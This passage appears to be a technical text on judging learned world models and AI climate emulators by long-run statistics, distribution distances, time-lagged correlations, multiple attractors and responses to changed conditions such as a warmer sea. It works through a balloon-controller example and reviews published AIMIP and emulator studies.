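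Measured against ERA5, the AI ensemble's smaller spread was somewhat too narrow for temperature and for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, while the physics-based ensemble's spread was too wide by a larger margin. But the AI models were also trained on ERA5 data for these years, so the comparison favours them. When the sea surface was 2 degrees warmer than in the record, the variance in land temperature between AI models roughly doubled to 1.42 K². *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) cautions that the spread between AI models can reflect differences in their design and is not directly comparable with the spread between physics-based models.

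Landsberg and colleagues' calibration test also differs from the rank histogram of a weather forecast, because they pooled all the months at each location and checked where the ERA5 values fell in the combined distribution. A flat result would mean that the models produce warm and cold months about as often as the real climate does, even if those months fall in the wrong years.

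## Comparing the long-run statistics of model and world

Long-run statistics are averages, distributions, correlations and event frequencies measured over a long trajectory. Comparing them does not require the model to predict when each event, such as a storm, happens, so the comparison still works after exact prediction has failed. It can also reveal errors too small to notice in a single step.

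Suppose a controller holds a balloon near its station, and let $x$ be the balloon's displacement to the east in kilometres:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

At each step the controller removes a fixed share of the displacement, leaving a fraction $a$, and gusts add a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1. In the long run the variance $V$ of the displacement stops changing, so $V = a^2V + 1$ and $V = 1/(1-a^2)$. If the true value of $a$ is 0.99, the long-run variance is 50.3, but a model with $a = 0.995$ gives 100.3.

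One-step errors hardly distinguish the two. Even a perfect model has a mean squared error of 1 because of the gusts, and the wrong coefficient adds only $0.005^2 \times 50.3$, or about 0.0013. But if the gusts follow a bell curve, the real balloon is more than 15 kilometres from the station 3 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the simulated one.

### Running the test

The evaluator proceeds as follows:

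1. Run the model on its own outputs, under the policy that produced the record, for at least as long as the record and well beyond the length of the training sequences.
2. Check that every run stays within physically possible limits.
3. Discard the beginning of each run, while the state is still settling onto the attractor.
4. Choose the statistics that bear on the decision, preferably before seeing any results.
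5. Compute them in the same way for model and record, and judge the difference against the differences between separate stretches of the record.

A match holds only for the policy in step 1, since another policy would take the balloon to other places.

Short test runs can miss that a model fails completely on longer ones. In *Physics is the Best Teacher*, Chiang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model on five chaotic systems. One network received the time since the start of the trajectory as an input. Its error in the distribution of states was 0.35 when trained on whole trajectories, but 3.8 when trained on first halves and run for the full length. The same network without the time input scored 0.24 and 0.23, respectively.

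Some models become unstable before a long run ends. Pallotta, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*, ran four learned models of the atmosphere over recent decades. They obtained ten stable runs each from ACE2 and the original NeuralGCM, though NeuralGCM needed a correction that holds a global average of surface pressure fixed. Of two NeuralGCM versions built to handle rainfall, NeuralGCM-evap produced three runs that were stable to the end of 2014 and NeuralGCM-precip produced none. An evaluator should report the share of failed runs, because statistics from the stable runs alone make a model look better than it is.

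A run can also stay bounded and still be wrong. In *DySLIM*, Schiff, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The values grew without limit under one standard training method and stayed finite under another, but in the second case the network moved to a different attractor, on which the pattern drifted steadily to the right.

How much to discard in step 3 depends on the model. If the balloon starts 50 kilometres from the station, the true controller reduces its average displacement to 0.3 kilometres within 500 steps, but in the model with $a = 0.995$ the average is still 4 kilometres. In practice, one can start runs from widely separated states and wait until their statistics agree. If they never agree, the model may have several attractors.

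### Distances between distributions

The Wasserstein distance is how far probability must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. In one dimension, the evaluator can compute it by sorting two samples of equal size and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank. The distance is in the same units as the quantity being measured, so it is easy to compare with a tolerance. The faulty balloon model is 2.3 kilometres from the truth by this measure.

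In high dimensions, the Wasserstein distance requires a lot of computation and very large samples. The sliced version projects the states onto many random directions and averages the one-dimensional distances. The Sinkhorn divergence approximates the full distance faster, but Schiff and colleagues found that it no longer separated good models from bad ones on a simulated fluid with 4,096 variables.

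The energy distance needs only the average distances between randomly chosen states. Let $X$ and $X'$ be independent states of the world, and $Y$ and $Y'$ independent states of the model:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. Otherwise it is positive.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a measure of similarity $\kappa$ in place of distance:

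$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(X,Y), \qquad \kappa(u,v) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\|u-v\|^2}$$

The similarity is 1 for identical states and approaches 0 for distant ones. The width $\sigma$ sets the scale at which the measure is sensitive, so differences much finer or coarser than $\sigma$ barely affect it. Schiff and colleagues therefore add up similarities with several widths. They chose the MMD partly because its sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent samples, whatever the number of dimensions. The energy distance is a special case of the MMD that uses negative distance as the similarity.

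All these measures give little weight to rare events. Suppose storms raise the wind from 10 to 30 metres per second for one thousandth of the time. A model that omits the storms but is otherwise correct has a Wasserstein distance of only 0.02 metres per second from the world. The measures also ignore the order of the states, so shuffling a rollout would not change the result.

### Timing, stretching and rare events

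Other statistics cover what the distances leave out, and each has gaps of its own.

| Statistic | What it measures | Faults it detects | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagged correlation | How closely a quantity follows its own value some steps earlier | Changes that come too quickly or too slowly | Events that run backwards |
| Power spectrum | How the variance divides among frequencies | Missing or exaggerated cycles | Events that run backwards |
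| Lyapunov spectrum | The average rate of stretching or squeezing in each direction | Loss of chaos, or squeezing that is too weak | An attractor in the wrong place |
| Fractal dimension | How the attractor fills the space around it | Collapse onto a cycle, or noise that blurs fine structure | The wrong order or speed of motion |
| Regime transitions | How long the system stays in one mode and which mode follows | A model that gets stuck or switches too often | Errors within a mode |
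| Extremes | The size and frequency of rare events | Storms that are too weak or too rare | Errors in ordinary conditions |

Lagged correlations and power spectra contain the same information, because each is the Fourier transform of the other. If the real wind builds slowly and then collapses, a model in which it rises suddenly and fades slowly can match both statistics perfectly. The distribution of changes from one step to the next reveals the error, because the real wind has many small rises and a few large falls.

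The correlation dimension is a common estimate of fractal dimension. It equals $D$ if the share of pairs of states closer together than $r$ grows in proportion to $r^D$ when $r$ is small. The dimension is 1 for a repeating cycle, slightly above 2 for the Lorenz attractor, and 3 for noise that fills three-dimensional space.

An evaluator can study regime transitions in the Lorenz system by counting the circuits on one lobe before each crossing to the other. For the balloon, the evaluator can count the days an easterly wind lasts before it turns.

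### How large a difference counts

Successive states resemble one another, so a long record contains fewer independent samples than steps. With $\rho_k$ for the correlation between values $k$ steps apart, the integrated correlation time $\tau$ and the effective sample size are

$$\tau = \frac12 + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_k, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{2\tau}$$

A record of 10,000 steps with an integrated correlation time of 50 steps is equivalent to about 100 independent samples. The standard error of an average over this record is a tenth of the quantity's standard deviation, whereas 10,000 independent samples would reduce it to a hundredth. The frequencies of rare events are the hardest to estimate. If an event never occurs in 100 independent samples, its true frequency could still be as high as 3 per cent.

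An evaluator can use the record to set the threshold for a pass. The evaluator splits the record into separate stretches, computes the distance between each pair, and checks whether the model is further from the record than the stretches are from one another. For weather, each stretch should cover whole years, so that differences between winter and summer do not raise the threshold. Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) did the equivalent in simulation in *Watch your neighbors*. They took two independent sets of 5,000 states from the true attractor, advanced both with the true equations, and used the average MMD² between them as the best score a model could be expected to achieve.

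A short record makes the test too easy to pass. For the real balloon, $\tau$ is 99.5, so 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 50 independent samples. The average positions in two stretches of that length typically differ by 1.1 kilometres, and the Wasserstein distance between the stretches is at least as large as that difference. The faulty model's distance of 2.3 kilometres is about twice as large. For stretches of 1,000 steps, the typical difference is 3.4 kilometres, so the faulty model looks no worse than the record.

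A better statistic can help. Over 10,000 steps, the measured variance of the real balloon's position has a standard error of 14 per cent, so a model with double the variance is easy to detect. Before trusting a model that passes, the evaluator should damage it on purpose, for example by doubling its variance, and confirm that the damaged version fails.

### Right distribution, wrong dynamics

Even a perfect match between distributions is weak evidence on its own. A model that returns every state unchanged can produce one. If the evaluator starts it from 5,000 recorded states and runs it for a thousand steps, the final states still match the record's distribution exactly. A single long run would expose this model, because it would stay at one point. But a model that ignores its input and returns a random state from the record would pass both tests.

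Neither model is useful to a planner, because actions have no effect in either. Both can be told apart from the real balloon using time-lagged statistics. The real balloon's positions 50 steps apart have a correlation of $0.99^{50}$, or 0.61, while the correlation is 1 in the model that never moves and 0 in the model that draws at random. The choice of lag matters, because at one step the real correlation is 0.99, which is hard to tell from 1.

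Training can produce a model whose state never changes. In *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification*, Botvinick-Greenhouse, Martin and Yang (2024) trained a network with more than 10,000 parameters only to preserve the distribution of states on the Lorenz attractor, and it learned to return its input. When they also required it to match the joint distribution of values at several successive times, it reproduced the attractor.

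They proved a theorem that explains why comparing values at several successive times helps. If two systems have the same joint distribution of $m+1$ successive values of almost any smooth measured quantity, then a continuous, reversible change of coordinates turns the motion of one into the motion of the other. Here $m$ is any whole number greater than twice the dimension of the attractor, so six values are enough for the Lorenz system. The theorem requires an exact match, which no finite record can establish, and it covers only states on the attractor, which a planner may leave when it tries unfamiliar actions.

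A model can also score well on long-run statistics by replaying its data. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (Lim, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces FreeFM, a forecaster that needs no training. At each step, FreeFM finds recorded states near the current one, blends the changes that followed them, and applies a small correction. On 135 chaotic systems, it reproduced the correlation dimension and the distribution of states better than seven fitted models, including a transformer and an LSTM.

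Unlike the two useless models, FreeFM produces realistic motion wherever the record is dense. Lim and colleagues warn that it performs less well when data are sparse, the system has many dimensions, or conditions change. FreeFM is a sensible baseline because if a world model cannot beat it on long-run statistics, those statistics provide no evidence that the world model has learned more than the record contains.

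### Lessons from climate modelling

Climate scientists have judged simulators by their statistics for decades, and they rarely rely on one run. They measure natural variability by the spread among runs started from slightly different states. If the observed climate lies within that spread, the difference between model and observations is not evidence of a fault. There is only one observed climate, so the spread has to come from the model, and a model with too much variability is more likely to pass the test.

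They also use many metrics at once. Pallotta and colleagues scored the learned models with a standard set of programs from PCMDI, a climate-model evaluation centre in California. PCMDI's *AIMIP (PROTOTYPE)* page has interactive plots from the analysis. ACE2's map of average rainfall had a typical error of 0.80 millimetres a day and a correlation of 0.93 with observations. NeuralGCM-evap did much worse, with an error of 2.60 millimetres a day and a correlation of 0.63.

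The ranking was reversed for the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of tropical rain that travels east over 30 to 60 days. In the observed northern winter, rainfall patterns of this kind have 2.49 times as much power moving east as moving west. The ratio was about 2.5 in NeuralGCM-evap and 2.05 in ACE2, so judging the models by this ratio alone would favor NeuralGCM-evap, despite its far worse rainfall map.

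Some metrics are too easy because the inputs contain the answer. Pallotta and colleagues left out a detailed assessment of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, because they had supplied the models with observed sea temperatures. Both models they checked followed the El Niño index with a correlation above 0.95. Similarly, an evaluator who supplies the balloon model with recorded winds cannot credit it for realistic winds. ACE2 had also trained on data from 1940 to 2020, which include the test years, so its good scores are weak evidence of how it would perform in new conditions.

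A subtler problem is that errors can cancel when climate modellers tune uncertain parameters to make certain averages match observations. For example, a model with too few clouds can still reflect the right amount of sunlight if its clouds are too bright.

In the balloon model, two errors can cancel completely in the long-run distribution of positions. If the coefficient stays at the wrong value, 0.995, but the variance of the gusts is reduced from 1 to 0.501, the long-run variance becomes 50.3 and the whole distribution is exactly right. But positions 50 steps apart have a correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.61, and a steady extra wind of 0.1 kilometres per step would move the model's average position by 20 kilometres, compared with 10 for the real balloon.

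A match on a statistic that the developers used for tuning shows only that the model had enough adjustable parameters to produce it. The evaluator should therefore ask which statistics they used for tuning and rely mainly on the others.

### Training models to match statistics

Some training methods use long-run statistics directly. DySLIM, by Schiff and colleagues, adds two terms to an ordinary loss for short forecasts. Both terms measure the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the states the model reaches after several steps and a sample of real states. One uses the starting states as the sample, and the other uses the states the real system reached after the same number of steps. The ordinary loss is still needed because a model that always predicted no change would satisfy both added terms.

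They tested it on a turbulent two-dimensional flow. For networks otherwise trained only on single steps, the Wasserstein error at individual points fell from 0.162 to 0.056, and the error in correlations over time fell from 0.054 to 0.025. But an error measure for the energy spectrum that emphasises the strongest motions rose from 0.0044 to 0.0085. For networks trained with a method that exposes them to their own errors, the Wasserstein error hardly changed (0.046 to 0.045), while the error in time correlations fell from 0.037 to 0.007, an improvement that comparing distributions alone would have missed.

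Ko and colleagues match local behaviour instead. Their method takes the recorded neighbours of each state and compares where the model sends them with where the real system sent them. It thus learns how the dynamics stretch and squeeze the region around each state without the real system's Jacobians, which Park and colleagues' derivative matching needs. Differences between a state and its closest neighbours would be mostly measurement noise, so the method uses only neighbours in a ring around the state.

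They compared neighbourhood training with DySLIM and ordinary training on three chaotic systems of three to six variables. With 1 per cent noise in the data, all three methods learned the attractor. As the noise rose to 10 per cent, the long-run distribution from ordinary training became increasingly wrong, while those from the other two methods stayed much closer to the true one. DySLIM matched the distribution slightly better, but neighbourhood training gave more accurate Jacobians throughout and the best Lyapunov exponents.

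These results come from small systems, with three training runs per setting. Ko and colleagues also used noise-free data to choose the settings of both methods, which a developer with only real measurements could not do.

Better short-term forecasts do not guarantee better long-run statistics. In one comparison by Chiang and colleagues, adding the known equations as a training signal cut the average forecast error from 0.46 to 0.31, but the error in the distribution of states rose slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22. Another way of using the same equations improved both. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) similarly finds that, in a model with only two parameters, some training strategies give the best short-term forecasts and others the best long-run behaviour.

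A statistic used in the training loss is no longer an independent check. The evaluator needs statistics that the developers did not train on, computed from a part of the record they did not use.

### Systems with several attractors

Everything so far assumes that one long run includes all the behaviour that matters. But many systems have several attractors, each with its own basin (the set of starting states that lead to it). A balloon can drift around its station for months or lose gas and end on the ground. If the log contains only flights that stayed up, its statistics give no information about balloons that come down.

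In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of failure by averaging the sliced Wasserstein distance between model and world over starting states from the whole space. They proved that the error from missing one attractor is proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. Missing an attractor with a small basin therefore hardly affects the score, even if that basin is the one in which the balloon crashes.

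They also proved that data from one basin do not determine the others. Among sufficiently flexible models, infinitely many reproduce the observed basin perfectly and are wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount. More data from the same basin cannot rule them out. The exception is a method that builds equations from a fixed list of terms. If the list contains the right terms, one suitable trajectory can be enough to determine the other basins.

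Göring and colleagues experimented with the Duffing system, an oscillator that comes to rest at one of two points. Each point has a basin, the set of starting states that lead to it. Three common types of model, trained on four trajectories from one basin, all failed to reproduce the other. The researchers then took 20 networks that had learned both basins and continued training them on data from only one. The error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed. A developer who fine-tunes a world model on recent, uneventful flights could likewise erase what it had learned about crashes, and tests on uneventful flights would not show the loss.

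Later work found that some models do better than these experiments suggest. In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) used reservoir computers, which are random networks where training adjusts only the output layer. After training on ten trajectories from one Duffing basin, a reservoir computer predicted the other resting point and most of its basin. This worked only if the training trajectories began far enough from the resting points. When they all began close to the resting points, the model predicted trajectories that settled at a resting point that doesn't exist.

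In a harder test, a pendulum swings above three magnets and comes to rest over one of them. The reservoir computer trained on 100 trajectories that all ended at the same magnet. It then predicted the correct magnet for 67 per cent of new starting points, compared with 47 per cent for guessing the nearest magnet. Only 9 of 90,000 predictions ended at an attractor that the real system does not have.

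These results do not contradict the theorem, which allows that a training method may happen to favour the right model. Norton and colleagues suggest that their method favours simple models. Both of their systems are also unusually easy cases, because each unseen basin is a mirrored or rotated copy of the one in the data, a symmetry that does not exist between flying and crashing.

In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) study a related failure that occurs when a change in conditions creates attractors absent from the training data or destroys existing ones. They trace it partly to models in which one learned feature controls both where the resting points lie and how the system moves around them. After they gave location and motion separate features and made other changes, the models predicted accurately in some regimes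 outside their training data.

If a system may have several attractors, the evaluator should start rollouts from the whole range of states a planner could reach and record where each rollout ends. The evaluator can then check the predicted endings by running real trials from a few of those starts, giving priority to starts near a boundary between basins and to any basin the agent must avoid.

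## Testing the response to changed conditions

An agent's actions change the conditions in which its environment runs. If the balloon's designers replace a rule that reacts to drift at once with one that waits, the balloon will fly through different winds, and statistics from the old flights will no longer describe it. Climate scientists face the same difficulty with rising greenhouse gases. They use the term "forced response" for the change in long-run statistics that follows a change in outside conditions. A model can match the long-run distribution of an undisturbed system exactly and still get the forced response wrong.

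### Two systems with the same distribution

Let $x=(x_1,x_2)$ be a balloon's displacement east and north of its station, in tens of kilometres, and suppose that it follows

$$dx = (-I+wJ)\,x\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW,\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The term $-I$ pulls the balloon back to the station, $wJ$ carries it clockwise around the station at a rate $w$, and $dW$ stands for random gusts. In the long run the covariance $\Sigma$ stops changing, which requires

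$$(-I+wJ)\,\Sigma+\Sigma\,(-I+wJ)^\top+2I=0$$

Because $J+J^\top=0$, the solution is $\Sigma=I$ for every $w$. A balloon that circles its station therefore has the same bell-shaped distribution of positions as one that doesn't.

Now add a constant push $f$. The mean position $m$ settles where $(-I+wJ)\,m+f=0$. For a push of strength 1 to the east, $f=(1,0)$, this gives

$$m=\frac{1}{1+w^2}\,(1,\,-w)$$

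With $w=0$ the balloon moves to $(1,0)$ on average, and with $w=2$ it moves to $(0.2,-0.4)$. If the real balloon has $w=2$ but the model has $w=0$, a planner using the model to hold the balloon one unit to the east will push east, and the balloon will end up farther south than east. The correct push is $(1,2)$, which points more north than east. Comparing the two distributions of positions cannot reveal this error, however long the record is.

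Lagged correlations do reveal it. The correlation of $x_1$ with its own value a time $t$ earlier is $e^{-t}\cos wt$, which at $t=1$ is 0.37 for the model and −0.15 for the real balloon.

### What an undisturbed record can reveal

The lagged correlations also give the response itself. Suppose a small push moves every state by $\delta$ at time 0. The density of states changes from $p(x)$ to

$$p(x-\delta)\approx p(x)\,\big[1-\delta\cdot\nabla\log p(x)\big]$$

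The pushed states are thus distributed like the undisturbed ones with slightly different weights. An evaluator can apply those weights to an undisturbed record and see what followed. The average of any quantity $A$ at a later time $t$ changes by

$$\delta\langle A(t)\rangle=-\big\langle A(x(t))\;\delta\cdot\nabla\log p(x(0))\big\rangle$$

For a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero, this reduces to a formula for the response of the mean to a unit push:

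$$R(t)=C(t)\,C(0)^{-1},\qquad C(t)=\big\langle x(t)\,x(0)^\top\big\rangle$$

In the balloon example, the response to an eastward impulse is $e^{-t}(\cos wt,\,-\sin wt)$. A constant push is a series of small impulses, so its effect is the integral of this response over all $t$. With $w=2$ the integral is $(0.2,-0.4)$, so we get the same answer as before without having to push the balloon.

Physicists call this a fluctuation-dissipation relation. It holds because a system recovers from a small push the same way it recovers from its own random fluctuations. According to *A fusion of concepts* (2026), Leith brought Kubo's version of the theorem into climate science in 1975, and Ruelle later developed a response theory for chaotic systems.

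Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, proposes linear response as a test of learned models. Nobody can try every possible disturbance, but the impulse response gives the effect of any small one, including one that varies over time:

$$\Delta_k(t)=\sum_j\int_0^t R_{kj}(t-s)\,f_j(s)\,ds$$

Here $\Delta_k(t)$ is the change in the average of variable $k$ at time $t$, $f_j(s)$ is the push on variable $j$ at the earlier time $s$, and $R_{kj}$ is the response of variable $k$ to an impulse on variable $j$. The evaluator can estimate the world's $R$ from its record, measure the model's response by pushing the model directly, and compare the two.

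The estimate assumes that the push is small and that the evaluator knows how an action displaces the state, which the record of an untouched system does not show. The record must also include every variable that matters. If it omits the wind, a gust that has just begun looks like a displacement with no cause, and the estimated recovery from displacements will be wrong. The density $p$ must be smooth, but the attractor of a deterministic chaotic system has zero volume, so a push can move the state off the attractor, where the record has no data. Slow responses are the hardest to estimate because correlations at long lags are small and noisy.

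### Where linear response fails

With very weak noise and no push ($f=0$), the system $\dot x=x-x^3+f$ stays near one of two resting points, −1 or 1. For a state starting at −1, linear response predicts a shift of $f/2$, which is accurate for small pushes. But the left resting point disappears at a tipping point, $f=0.385$, and the state then jumps to about 1.15, whereas the linear formula predicts −0.81. A record from the left side alone does not show where the state will land.

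The response can also be irregular without any such jump. The map $x\mapsto rx(1-x)$ can be chaotic when $r$ is just below 3.828, but it settles into a cycle of three values when $r$ is just above it. Values of $r$ that give stable cycles lie arbitrarily close to those that give chaos, so long-run averages need not change smoothly with $r$. Noise smooths out this irregularity, so linear response is more useful for real systems than for idealised ones.

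Climate modellers mostly avoid these difficulties by simulating the change directly, so the change need not be small. Researchers can do the same with small learned models if they have the true equations. *Discrete-time reduced-order modeling of multiscale turbulent systems* (2026) describes applying a constant push to one variable, as large as that variable's standard deviation. Across 100,000 simulated runs, two learned models predicted well how another variable's mean and variance responded. The better model used constraints that the researchers had inferred from the linear response at the shortest times.

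Falasca trained neural models on a very long simulation of the triad model, a small system with the general structure of a climate model. A network that received the full state reproduced both the undisturbed statistics and the responses to disturbances. When some variables were hidden, success depended on which variables the network modelled and how it represented the others. Falasca also warns that a model can get the response of the mean right but the response of the variance wrong. A rule that left the balloon's average position unchanged but widened the spread would put it out of radio range for more hours.

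### Eight climate models and a warmer sea

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared the responses of eight learned models of the atmosphere from six groups. The groups trained their models on the ERA5 reconstruction for 1979 to 2014 and kept 2015 to 2024 for testing. Each model simulated the whole period five times, with observed sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs. The rules excluded carbon dioxide as an input because it rises steadily, so a model could use it to identify the date and learn when past events happened. For comparison, the study included one run of a physics-based model, GFDL-CM4, but that run ended in 2014.

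Henn and colleagues applied five criteria:

- **Average climate.** Most learned models were closer to ERA5 than GFDL-CM4 was. Their errors tended to be larger in the test years, when most were too cold.
- **Trends.** Most models got the direction of the 1979–2014 trends right but underestimated their size. ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 also missed much of the extra warming after 2014, which the others captured better.
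- **Response to El Niño.** Most models reproduced the changes in temperature and rain that accompany a warm tropical Pacific, with slightly smaller errors than GFDL-CM4. MD-1.5 did somewhat worse.
- **Daily variability.** For most variables other than rain, day-to-day variation was typically 2 to 10 per cent too small. MD-1.5 takes monthly steps, so this criterion did not apply to it.
- **Warmer seas.** The groups repeated the simulations with every sea temperature raised by 2 K and then by 4 K. Here the models disagreed far more than on the other criteria.

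Physics-based models predict that land warms more than the sea in such an experiment. Three of the learned models cooled the land instead.

| Model | Sea-temperature input over land in the warming runs | Response over land |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | None needed; learned land values take its place | Warms more than the sea, much as in GFDL-CM4 |
| DLESyM | Interpolated from the sea and warmed with it | Warms more than the sea, much as in GFDL-CM4 |
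| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | An average value, left unchanged | Warms, but without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | None needed; the model predicts land temperature | Cools |
| cBottle-1.3 | A constant 290 K, left unchanged | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | An average value, left unchanged | Cools |

The eighth model, NeuralGCM, shares its underlying simulation with NeuralGCM-HRD and differs in the resolution of its output.

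Using a constant value over land might explain some of the cooling, since the training data contain no examples of a warmer sea beside unchanged land. But it can't be the whole explanation, because ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM-HRD don't use filled-in values and their responses still have opposite signs. In *Reviewer Comments on “AIMIP Phase 1”*, a journal referee objected that the models did not all receive the same disturbance and that nobody had measured how much of the disagreement this caused. The referee also considered one run of one physics-based model too little to represent such models in general, and ten years too short for testing trends without confidence intervals. DLESyM had trained on the first 18 months of the test period.

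These objections weaken the ranking of the models more than they weaken the main result. The training record contains many El Niños but no uniformly warmer ocean, and good responses to El Niños did not carry over to uniform warming. Likewise, a balloon model that responds correctly to the altitude changes in its log may respond wrongly to a manoeuvre that the old controller never made.

### The right warming from the wrong input

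In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter and colleagues examined whether the models produce past warming for the right reasons. From 1981 to 2014, land warmed by 0.96 K in ERA5. The middle 90 per cent of physics-based runs warmed by 0.63 to 1.06 K, compared with −0.28 to 1.18 K for the AIMIP runs. The AIMIP runs differed this widely even though the models' training data included the observed warming.

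They then ran a separate model, ACE2-ERA5, which does take carbon dioxide as an input. With the observed rise in carbon dioxide, it reproduced the warming over land. When they held carbon dioxide fixed but kept the same observed sea temperatures, that warming vanished. By contrast, in Baxter and colleagues' runs of physics-based models, average land warming was 0.90 K with all outside influences and 0.60 K, about two thirds as much, when only the observed seas and ice changed.

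We cannot tell from the training record how much of the land warming to attribute to sea temperature and how much to carbon dioxide, because the two rose together. Suppose land warming is $\alpha s+\beta c$, where $s$ and $c$ are the rises in sea temperature and carbon dioxide, each scaled to reach 1 by the end of the period. If $s$ and $c$ always rise in step, the data determine only the sum $\alpha+\beta$. A model with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.3$ therefore fits the past exactly as well as one with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.9$. If sea temperature rises by the same amount again but carbon dioxide is held fixed, the first model predicts 0.6 K of warming and the second predicts none.

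Leaving carbon dioxide out of the inputs creates the opposite error, because a model can then attribute the gas's effects to the sea. Most AIMIP models reproduced the observed cooling of the lower stratosphere, although carbon dioxide and ozone cause much of it and neither was an input. The correlation between cBottle-1.3's output and the regular reversal of winds high above the equator was 0.98 in the training years and −0.1 afterwards. The model had evidently retrieved the sequence from its training data without learning the mechanism.

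ACE2-ERA5 divided some effects wrongly between their causes, but it matched the physics-based comparison for one pattern of summer winds over Europe. In both, 31 per cent of the trend remained when carbon dioxide was held fixed. An evaluator therefore has to test each response that matters to the decision.

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, fixed the problem by changing the training data. One earlier version of the model had learned only from climates in which ocean and carbon dioxide were in balance. When they abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide, its atmosphere jumped almost at once to the fully warmed state, without conserving energy, while the ocean was still cool. The team then used a physics-based model to run nine five-year simulations in which the sea warmed by 1 K a year and carbon dioxide changed independently.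 Every 30 days they set its concentration to

$$X=2^{n}X_0,\qquad n\ \text{drawn uniformly from}\ [-2,2]$$

where the central value $X_0$ was one, two or four times the recent level. After training on a mixture that included these runs, a new model simulated both a 4 K warmer sea and an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide accurately. It needed about 25 per cent fewer training samples than either of two earlier versions. Models trained only on observations cannot use this remedy, because nobody can randomise the real atmosphere's carbon dioxide. They could learn from such simulations, but would then inherit the simulator's errors.

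### Emulators that respond plausibly

Some learned climate models do respond plausibly, and NeuralGCM is the best example in AIMIP. It combines a learned component with a solver for the equations of large-scale air motion, which can carry warmth from sea to land even in conditions absent from the training data. Its past land warming also followed ERA5 closely, but this match is less reassuring than it looks because the model had no carbon dioxide input, and physics-based models produce only about two thirds of the warming from the seas and ice alone. NeuralGCM's learned response to the sea may therefore include some of the effect of carbon dioxide.

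Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, found that the learned models ACE2 and NeuralGCM both matched the observed warming high in the tropical atmosphere, which physics-based models overestimate. They matched it in both training and test years. But both underestimated the trend in the hottest days in the southwestern United States, and neither captured the drying there.

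In *LUCIE-3D*, Guan, Arcomano and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of the same name on ERA5, with carbon dioxide as an input. The simulated surface warmed by 0.20 K per decade, almost exactly the observed rate, and the stratosphere cooled as expected, though somewhat too fast. When carbon dioxide was held fixed, the warming disappeared. Guan and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the effect of carbon dioxide rather than memorised a trend, though the experiment can be read in other ways.

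A second version also received observed sea temperatures. Holding carbon dioxide constant cut its warming from 0.21 to 0.01 K per decade, even though the sea temperatures in its input kept rising. Air above a warming sea should warm too, so this looks like the same error as in ACE2-ERA5. When Guan and colleagues raised the sea temperatures by 2 and 4 K, northern land cooled at first. Smoothing the artificial jump in temperature at the coast and retraining the model removed the cooling, but the overall warming was still too weak.

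### Substitutes for an unobserved future

When an evaluator cannot observe the changed conditions, the easiest substitute is a change of season. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained up to 200 small networks per region to predict monthly rainfall. For one test, they trained on cool seasons and tested on warm ones. For the other, they trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, networks that did better on the seasonal test also did significantly better on the later period. The comparison was unreliable where climate change had altered conditions too little to separate good networks from bad ones.

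To allow for seasons that are harder to predict than others, they divided each model's error by the error of a model trained on the season in question:

$$e_r(i,j)=\frac{L(f_i(X_j))}{L(f_j(X_j))}$$

Here $f_i$ is the model trained on season $i$, $X_j$ is test data from season $j$, and $L$ is the average error. Across 336 models of small-scale atmospheric processes, this ratio generally rose with the energy distance between the two seasons. The balloon's designers could likewise train on winter flights and test on summer ones. This would assess their training method rather than their finished model, which was trained on every season. It would also measure prediction error under new conditions, which is not quite the same as error in the model's response to one changed input.

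Past climates can test a trained model. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained an ocean model on a physics-based simulation of the preindustrial climate and then gave it the winds, heat flow and sunlight of 6,000 years ago. Earth's orbit was different then, which changed the seasons, but temperature and salinity seldom left the range in the training data. They compared the model's output with that of the same physics-based simulator.

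In the upper 1,000 metres of the tropical Pacific, the ocean model's response had a correlation of 0.64 with the simulator's and 73 per cent of its amplitude. A network given only the winds, heat flow and sunlight, and no ocean state, reached a correlation of 0.77, so much of that pattern can be inferred from the inputs without modelling how the ocean evolves. The change in the seasonal temperature range in the upper 500 metres of the Pacific was a better test, because the correlation was 0.87 for the ocean model and 0.27 for the other network. The ocean model failed to reproduce slow changes in the deep ocean.

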